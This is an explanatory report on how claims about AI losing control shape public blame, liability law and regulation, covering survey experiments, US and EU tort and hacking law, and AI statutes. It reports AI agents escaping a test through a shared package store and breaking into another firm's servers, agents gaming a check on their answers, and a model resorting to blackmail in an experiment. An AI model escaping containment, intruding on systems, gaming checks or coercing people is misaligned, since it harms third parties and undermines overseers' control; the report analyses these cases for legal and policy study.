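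Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also rated their agreement with statements about control, such as the claim that when AI systems become advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the data on the two technologies, the results favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including developers' responsibility and loss of control. For language models alone, the results on loss of control and on the AI's responsibility were inconclusive.

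The two experiments may not conflict. Epstein and colleagues changed the description of an event, then asked about that event. They acknowledge that their two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in the wording. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of general articles, then asked about harms the articles hadn't mentioned. A headline about a rogue model is closer to the first experiment, since it describes the incident that readers are judging. The second is better evidence that reading words like "think" doesn't quickly change how people assign responsibility for other harms, though Hou and colleagues allow that years of such language might.

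Their ranking question also can't show whether a reader blames everyone more. The three ranks always add up to six, so anyone who moves the AI up has to move a person or company down.

### Does the machine absorb the blame?

When people rate each party separately, blaming the AI doesn't seem to protect its developer. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments with 1,153 people in all. Participants read about an AI that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority, then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user each deserved. Those whose comments treated the AI as blameworthy blamed it about 1.8 points more than other participants did, after allowing for differences between the stories. They also blamed its developer about 0.3 points more. This is only a correlation, but if blaming the AI reduced the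 blame placed on its developer, these participants should have blamed the developer less than others did.

Details of what the system did wrong had more effect on how much people blamed the developer. In some versions, the AI gave the applicant's sex, or the patient's sex or race, as the reason for its decision. People then blamed the developer considerably more, but the AI hardly any more. Giving this reason accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in blame for the developer in the hiring story, and 6 or 7 per cent in the medical ones.

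In the third experiment, some of the 538 participants also read one sentence saying that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This is close to the claim that companies grow AI systems rather than build them, and it had no detectable effect on blame. However, it also barely changed participants' beliefs about how autonomous the system was, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger change in those beliefs would affect blame.

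Some other research does find a trade-off between machines and people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. In their own experiments, British and American participants read about an AI that hacks bank accounts and causes financial losses. In one of these experiments, about 160 people read one of three versions and rated blame from 0 to 100:

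| Who chose the goal and the method | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain influence | 73 | 49 |

The last version is the closest to the general claim, because the AI works out for itself that money would give it power. Yet people blamed the AI and the user almost exactly as much as when the AI had chosen a bad way to follow an order. Blame depended mainly on whether the user had asked for the crime. But with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect of the power-seeking motive, about half a standard deviation or more.

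The table leaves out the developer, whom Carro and Lagnado added in a later experiment. In one version, the developer found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions, with little difference between them. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. So people seemed to share some of the blame among the humans, but they didn't divide a fixed amount between humans and machines.

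Another experiment suggests that describing an AI system as several parts can also reduce the blame placed on the people involved. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Nobody has shown that the same happens to developers, but companies' explanations of incidents usually describe many components.

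People can still blame humans more than machines. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the banks, participants gave that person about 94 points of blame, compared with about 74 for an AI in the same position.

### The distraction hypothesis

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

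Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they reduced ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the estimate in the third experiment was an increase of 0.11 points. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

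This is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply push out the other in a reader's mind, but much weaker evidence about institutions, which have fixed amounts of space and money. A reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring at once, but a newspaper can't give the same front-page space to both, and a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. The experiments couldn't detect this competition because the researchers chose which headlines each person saw. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the findings leave open how such stories affect news agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

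To find out, researchers would have to follow news coverage, grants and regulators' work over time, and separate the effects of warnings from those of AI's own progress. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this second point about the argument that talk of extinction distracts by increasing hype and investment. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings did attract investment, that wouldn't show that anyone paid less attention to present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract people by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

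Anil Seth complained that talk of AI "civilizations" draws people's attention away from one cause of an event and toward another cause of the same event. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether one kind of risk distracts people from another, so their finding doesn't address his complaint.

### Expectations and support for rules

Making people fear AI is easier than changing whom they hold responsible. Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group, of 97 people, alarming articles that included an overview of catastrophic risks and an account of the experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Afterwards the group thought worse of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for that change was overwhelming. They also had less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence favoured little or no change in how responsible they held developers, and it was inconclusive on loss of control.

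Some of these comparisons are weak. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility, control and safety testing with different questions before and after the reading. On control, for example, they first asked people whether AI could influence opinions and later whether anyone could turn it off. A change in the answers might therefore be due to the different questions as much as to the articles. The finding about AI's overall effect on society is more reliable because it compares answers to a single question.

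One of the alarming articles reports that Geoffrey Hinton consoles himself for his part in developing AI by saying that somebody else would otherwise have done it. Its readers therefore saw the claim that AI will be developed anyway in its most common form, as an excuse, but they saw it alongside so much else that its effect on them can't be isolated. None of these experiments tests the message that AI is inevitable on its own, so they can't show whether hearing it from executives and governments makes readers fatalistic.

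Even people who fear losing control of AI may not do much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60 per cent of the public express concern about loss of control in various polls, and that the figure has held steady. In June 2025 the foundation behind the research surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

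Trippenbach and colleagues also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The researchers are campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. But they also take extinction seriously, which makes their finding that talking about it works badly more credible. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. These explanations are plausible, but they concern which dangers people respond to, so they don't show that blaming a particular design for those dangers would mobilise people any better.

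People's concern about AI also doesn't show who they think should act. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 400 US voters and 120 experts. It asked separately whether AI progress should pause, slow down, continue at its present pace or speed up, and whether companies, governments or international institutions should be responsible for managing the risks. Both questions are about how to deal with a problem, not who is to blame for it. Somebody could blame a company for an accident and want a government to manage the risk for that reason.

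Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies in their second experiment, but the main text of their article gives no result for it. It is therefore even less clear what readers of rival explanations would want governments to do than whom they would blame.

### An experiment that would compare the explanations

None of these studies gives one group the general claim about a failure and another group the claim that a specific design caused the same failure. Carro and Lagnado come closest. They describe a power-seeking AI in one experiment and a careless developer in another, but they never compare the two. So the evidence doesn't yet show whether people's opinions depend on which explanation they get.

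Research on factory closures offers a model. News reports blame closures on foreign competition, government policy, changing markets or outside shocks like the pandemic. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) used a survey experiment about General Motors closures in the United States and Canada to measure how these explanations affect blame and policy preferences.

An AI version could describe agents from a fictional company breaking into another firm's servers. Everyone would read the same facts, including the shared package store and the missed alerts, followed by one of four endings. In three of them, an independent investigator would conclude that capable systems tend to escape control however people build them, that nobody can reliably control systems made by today's methods, or that the company had isolated and tested its agents badly. The fourth would give no cause. The investigator's independence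 matters because readers might dismiss the first two explanations as excuses if they came from the company.

Changing only the explanation would be realistic, because that is what informed people disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures.

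The experiment could also vary two other things at no extra cost. Half the readers of each ending would see words like "rogue" and "decided", and half would see plainer wording for the same actions. This would separate the effect of the language from the effect of the explanation. Half of each of these groups would also read that other companies were certain to build such agents anyway, which would test the arrival claim. There would be 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions in all.

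To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual threshold for significance, researchers need about

16 / *d*²

people in each group. A difference of 0.2, somewhat smaller than those Epstein and colleagues found, therefore requires 400 people per explanation. That makes 1,600 in all, or 100 for each version. Finding out whether a word like "rogue" works differently under different explanations would take several times as many.

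Participants would rate the blame due to the agents, the engineers, the company's leaders and the government on separate scales, so that they could blame one more without blaming another less. They would rate the leaders twice, once for deciding to build the agents and once for how they had tested them. Participants would also say how likely they thought another break-in was, whether better precautions could prevent it, and how strongly they supported compulsory inspections, compensation for victims and a halt to building such agents. The researchers would need to check that people had understood and believed the explanation, since Lima and colleagues' sentence about learning made so little impression. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect had lasted.

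If readers of the general claim blamed the leaders less for poor testing but more for building the agents at all, they would be reasoning that no amount of testing could have made the agents safe, so the leaders should not have built them. If they blamed the leaders less for both, critics would be right to fear that the general claim lets companies escape blame. Someone who believes the sentence about other companies might sensibly give up on a halt but still want inspections and compensation. Only a fall in support for all three would be a sign of fatalism.

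## Who answers in law

Survey respondents can blame an AI agent for an accident, but a court has to decide who pays, and the agent has no money. American law gives the victim several legal grounds for suing, and the victim's best choice depends partly on why the AI system got out of control.

### One accident, three theories

Suppose a developer is testing how well its agents can hack. One agent gets out through a shared download server, breaks into the control system of a cold-storage firm and turns off the freezers, ruining $3 million worth of vaccines. The test had a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident like this. Giving each agent a separate server would have cost $100,000 and reduced the chance to 2 per cent.

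If the firm sues for negligence, it has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the loss. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it could be expected to prevent. Separate servers would have cost $100,000 and reduced the expected loss by $240,000, from $300,000 to $60,000, so by this test the developer was careless not to use them.

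That argument is a legal version of the specific-design claim. If the general claim were true, and the agents were just as likely to get out whatever the developer did, separate servers would not have reduced the expected loss. The firm would then have to argue that the developer should not have run the test at all. Courts deciding negligence cases usually consider how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it. Hand's comparison might not help the firm either, because if the test was worth $1 million to the developer, that would outweigh an expected loss of $300,000.

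The developer could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals test agents in the same way. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand's court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A design-defect claim is about the product more than the developer's conduct. It covers only products that somebody has sold or otherwise distributed, so suppose instead that a customer bought the agents, with the shared server included, and ran the test. Many American courts follow the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, which requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Separate servers would meet that requirement. But if nobody could control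 such systems, the developer could deny that any safer design existed, which would help its defense.

The firm might answer that the developer could have sold an agent that didn't know how to hack. Courts are wary of this argument. The Texas Supreme Court observed in 1995 that a motorcycle would be safer with two more wheels and a cab, but would no longer be a motorcycle. The law professor Robin Feldman similarly expects courts to weigh an alleged defect in an AI model against how fixing it would affect the product, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*.

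A developer is in a weaker position in California. Since 1978, manufacturers there have had to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once a victim has shown that the design caused the harm. Victims can also combine several legal theories in one suit. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco over a different matter, pleads negligence as well as strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn.

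Strict liability means having to pay for harm however careful you were. It applies to people who keep wild animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Institute defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The general claim works against the developer here, because arguing that no design would have been safer supports the victim's case that the risk remains despite reasonable care, which is the second of these two conditions.

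The specific-design claim has the opposite effect. In 1990 a federal appeals court heard a case about a railway tank car that had leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage that care.

Lawyers discussing AI agents easily confuse these theories. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and head of information security at the software company Ivanti, as saying that a tiger's owner is responsible if he puts no lock on the cage. This is an argument from negligence, since it depends on the missing lock. Under the usual American rule, a tiger's owner has to pay even if he locked the cage.

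The cold-storage firm's prospects would be roughly these:

| Theory | If separate servers would have cut the risk | If no design would have cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer probably pays | It probably doesn't, unless running the test was itself unreasonable |
| Design defect | The developer probably pays | It may escape where the victim must show a safer design |
| Strict liability | The developer may escape, because ordinary care would have been enough | It probably pays, if few others do such things |

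American procedure allows a defendant to argue both that no safer design existed and that ordinary care makes the activity safe, though a jury may notice the tension between the two arguments. The developer's position is strongest if it installed separate servers and the remaining 2 per cent risk came true. It would have taken the sensible precaution, nobody could point to a safer design, and a court might not consider 2 per cent highly significant, so the firm suing it could lose on all three theories.

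### Should careful developers pay too?

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers liable even if they weren't negligent. To win a negligence case, a victim has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and for the most worrying failures, nobody may know what that precaution is. Weil needs only the claim about current methods for this argument, not the general claim about intelligence, because reasonable care means the care that people know how to take now.

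Strict liability would also change what developers do. A developer that is liable only for negligence can ignore the risk that remains after it installs separate servers, even though that risk costs other people an average of $60,000 per test. If it had to pay for every accident, it would skip any test worth less than $60,000 to the developer. It would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require.

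A company can't compensate anybody for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills everyone. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk. Suppose that each deployment of a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident the developer can pay for, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The catastrophe costs $10 million per deployment on average. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add

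$10 million ÷ (1/1,000) = $10 billion

to the damages for each smaller accident. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

The proposal would need changes in the law. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and $10 billion is more than 3,000 times the value of the vaccines. The calculation also requires the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

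One objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its systems do but could not charge for all the good. If an agent helps scientists find a cheap drug, for example, most of the benefit goes to patients. The developer might therefore hold back a system that would do more good than harm. This is a serious objection, but a government that wants more such systems could subsidise them instead of leaving the people harmed by accidents to pay for them.

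Weil's argument is weaker on common usage. Driving is dangerous even when drivers are careful, but courts don't make drivers strictly liable, because nearly everybody drives. Whether the AI activity counts as common may depend on whether a judge defines it as using AI, which more than a billion people do, or as running thousands of hacking agents at once, which only a few companies do. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is also limited to physical harm. Ruined vaccines qualify, but the data and code that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face might not.

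### "The AI did it"

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

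The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also easy, because the chatbot was doing what the airline had deployed it to do, answering a customer's question on the airline's own website. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, did something nobody had asked them to do, to a company that wasn't a customer.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains, defendants can still argue that their conduct didn't lead to the injury or that others share responsibility. They can also dispute whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

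In the vaccine case, the developer could not simply blame the agent, but it could still argue that nobody could have expected an agent to attack a freezer, or that the cold-storage firm should have changed its default password. If a jury put 20 per cent of the fault on the firm, the firm's damages would fall from $3 million to $2.4 million. The developer could also argue that the agent would have escaped even with separate servers. AB 316 therefore still allows a company to use the general claim as an argument about causation. That argument is harder to make successfully than the excuse the law removed, because the company needs evidence about its own system and precautions.

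The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some victims to sue. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or identify a better design. A manufacturer cannot make an otherwise defective product safe by attaching a warning to it.

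The victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive eases that burden. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes that defect or link unless the company proves otherwise. This matters for AI because someone injured by a model can't reasonably be expected to explain its behaviour when the developer can't.

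Most member states are likely to keep a defence for companies when no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The defence therefore wouldn't help a developer that had long known about a problem but didn't know how to fix it.

The directive would still do little for Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. The directive also excludes products that nobody has put on the market or into service, such as the research model that most of OpenAI's agents ran on.

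### Hacking without a hacker

If people had done what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors could have charged them with hacking. The security expert Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. He also asked how the attack differed from the Morris Worm, which "was also an experiment that escaped the lab."

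In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weak security and designed the worm to spread quietly. It normally didn't copy itself onto a computer that reported already having a copy. Programmers could have blocked it with false reports, so Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would check each computer, and machines across the country filled up with copies and crashed. A jury convicted him, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

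Morris appealed, arguing that he had not meant to cause any damage. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), ruling that the government had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the harm that followed.

So *Morris* would help a prosecutor with the damage at Hugging Face but not with the access. Morris wrote his worm to guess passwords and exploit holes in other people's computers, and it did, though far too often. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its agents to break into practice targets, and no evidence has emerged that anyone there meant them to break into Hugging Face. The judges also noted that Congress had tightened the law in 1986 to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and an escape caused by poor isolation looks a lot like carelessness.

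The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the CFAA could apply anyway, under a provision about recklessly causing damage. They say that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the outside could be reckless. But the provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so it still requires intentional access. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update. They conclude that liability is plausible whether people call the intrusion "rogue AI" or "human hubris", which seems too optimistic for a criminal case.

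A prosecutor might try to show willful blindness instead. The Supreme Court has held that people can be treated as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers three cases: a user orders an agent to hack, a user gives a capable agent a vague order, and an agent does something nobody anticipated. The third is the hardest to prosecute, but the law firm thinks evidence that someone ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could make it easier.

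OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. They reacted calmly to the first message board, and the law professor Peter Salib infers from this that agents were probably trying such things all the time (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026, *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*). If he is right, the break-in was easier to foresee, which would help a victim suing for negligence. The staff's calm is weaker evidence of willful blindness, because failing to worry about something is different from deliberately avoiding finding out about it.

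The agents' written reasoning could become evidence of their developer's intent. Under federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and partly for the company's benefit. If an employee wrote that an attack was out of bounds and then carried it out, prosecutors would have strong evidence of intent, and many agents wrote the same thing. But an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, and, as Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. If a court did attribute an agent's apparent intentions to its developer, describing the agent in human terms would make the developer's position much worse.

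The intent problem affects civil cases too, because victims can sue under the CFAA only if someone has violated it. On 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. The ruling is of limited help to OpenAI because Perplexity's agents were acting for the customers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent to gain access, so it may not cover a company that was reckless or negligent.

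No prosecutor had charged OpenAI by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). By then, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators".

### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

Hugging Face is the obvious party to sue OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued on 29 September instead. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST attributes knowledge to the agents themselves and either knowledge or "willful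 blindness" to OpenAI's employees or officers.

LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But AB 316 only removes a defence, so LASST still has to prove that somebody whose knowledge counts in law knew. It must also show that it was itself injured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing people about the intrusion. LASST wants an injunction, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

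California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without showing an injury of his own. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

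Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the intrusion as the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The state makes the specific-design claim, and OpenAI answers with something close to the current-methods claim. OpenAI's reply may be true, but the owner of the tugs without radios could have given a similar reply. It helps OpenAI only if no reasonable precaution was available, and it suggests that OpenAI knew about the problem.

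Bonta uses the current-methods claim himself. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he cites OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The finding makes the company's decision to keep testing them look worse, but it may complicate his request for an injunction. A judge can order OpenAI to isolate its agents properly, but it is much less clear what to order if nobody knows how to supervise them.

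Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a more drastic remedy. He sued OpenAI in June, and on 28 September he applied in that suit for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. The injunction would make sense even if no particular safeguard were known to work.

### Can a company's warnings count against it?

AI companies have warned for years that their models might escape control. American courts generally allow a party to use its opponent's own statements as evidence, so a victim could show these warnings to a jury. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, but usually not the exact way it happened.

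But a warning is useful only if it was specific and early enough. A warning that superintelligence might one day end humanity is of little help in predicting whether this year's agents would break into another company's computers. OpenAI was much more specific in August, when it wrote that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, quotes this statement alongside Bonta's allegation that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI published the statement after the intrusion, so it is weak evidence of what the company could have foreseen in July, but it would be excellent evidence if something similar happened again. Mishcon de Reya likewise expects the next company to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the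 consequences.

For the July intrusion, OpenAI's internal records are likely to matter more than its public warnings. A message from an engineer who saw the first message board in May would show what somebody at the company knew about those agents. Stanciuc reports that, according to the state, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

Knowledge can matter outside negligence law too. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Traditionally, a dog's owner is strictly liable for an attack only if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. A "Beware of the dog" sign can help prove that he knew, but it isn't conclusive, because people also put up such signs to frighten burglars. An AI company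 could similarly argue that it issued its warnings to influence legislation or attract investors, but this defense would be awkward to present to a jury and might draw the attention of a regulator looking for misleading statements.

If courts treat warnings as evidence, companies may be tempted to stop giving them. American courts generally don't let a victim use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because companies might similarly put off repairs. This rule probably covers OpenAI's new sandboxes, but many courts would not extend it to a published analysis of what went wrong.

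A company that hides a danger from its customers may be liable for failing to warn them, and victims' lawyers can usually obtain its internal documents. Cohen and colleagues advise companies, before they reduce any safeguards, to write down the risks, the containment measures and who approved them, because a careful record can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. The same record would be damaging if it showed that the company had foreseen an escape and gone ahead without the listed precautions.

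Warning the public doesn't transfer the risk to the public. Somebody who reads a warning and uses a product anyway may have accepted some of the danger, but Hugging Face never agreed to join OpenAI's test. OpenAI and other technology companies have published a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority". LASST cites it as a sign that OpenAI expects other people to pay for the dangers it creates. A company might use such a letter to argue that a victim with poor security was partly at fault, but the victim could answer that the letter shows the company foresaw the danger.

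## What each framing asks regulators to do

Courts deal with most AI accidents after they happen. Legislators and regulators can try to prevent them, but the best rule depends on why AI systems get out of control.

Suppose a company wants to build a dam above a town. If no dam could ever hold in that valley, the government should forbid it. If engineers don't yet know how to build on that kind of rock, the government should make the company wait until they do. If the company's previous dam burst because of bad concrete, the government should send inspectors to test the concrete. And if a neighbouring country is going to build a dam upstream whatever anyone says, the town needs sirens and a way to higher ground.

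The four claims about AI suggest similar remedies:

| Claim | Remedy it suggests | Cost of the remedy if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| General | A lasting limit on capability, or a ban | People lose the benefits of systems they could have controlled |
| Current-methods | A pause until methods improve | The benefits arrive late |
| Specific-design | Testing, containment, incident reports and conditions on deployment | Companies follow every rule and still lose control |
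| Arrival | Preparation and resilience | Society pays to live with systems it could have prevented |

The framings correspond only loosely to particular remedies. The general claim that loss of control is a property of intelligence is not enough to support a ban, which must also be enforceable. People also support remedies that don't seem to fit their own view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt work on superintelligence, yet in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), one of its staff welcomed a Senate bill that would mainly test AI systems. The staff member valued the bill for creating an institution and giving the government a better view of the technology, both of which a government would need to enforce a ban.

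### Three legal definitions

Stix and colleagues note that the European Union's Code of Practice, a Californian statute and the Senate bill all use the phrase "loss of control", although policymakers do not agree on what it means. The three texts define it very differently.

The European Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The definition of loss of control in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Replit deletion met, concerns humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter lists several possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all of which are features of the model. Someone who read only this definition might conclude that the whole problem lies in the model.

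An appendix corrects that impression by listing three sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as evading oversight. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as "colluding" with other models. Affordances are what its circumstances allow, and include access to tools, the level of human oversight and poor security. OpenAI's shared package store would belong among the affordances. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also stresses that companies must look beyond capabilities.

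Companies that sign the Code define risk levels in advance and describe the safeguards each level would require. They also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest level their models have reached so far. Before putting a model on the market, they assess it, add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable, and assess it again. If no safeguard is good enough, they keep the model off the market. The Code therefore mostly follows the specific-design claim, but it could lead to one company's model being paused if current methods proved inadequate.

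California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, starts closer to the specific-design claim. According to the legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the danger arises "unless" developers build advanced systems "with careful diligence and reasonable precaution". The strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to cover risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months.

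The law counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

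The Hugging Face intrusion, in which a model broke into another company's servers, might not have triggered the duty to report a loss of control. It injured nobody and does not appear to have caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool a check on their answers, but lawyers could dispute whether this was the kind of deception the law describes and whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

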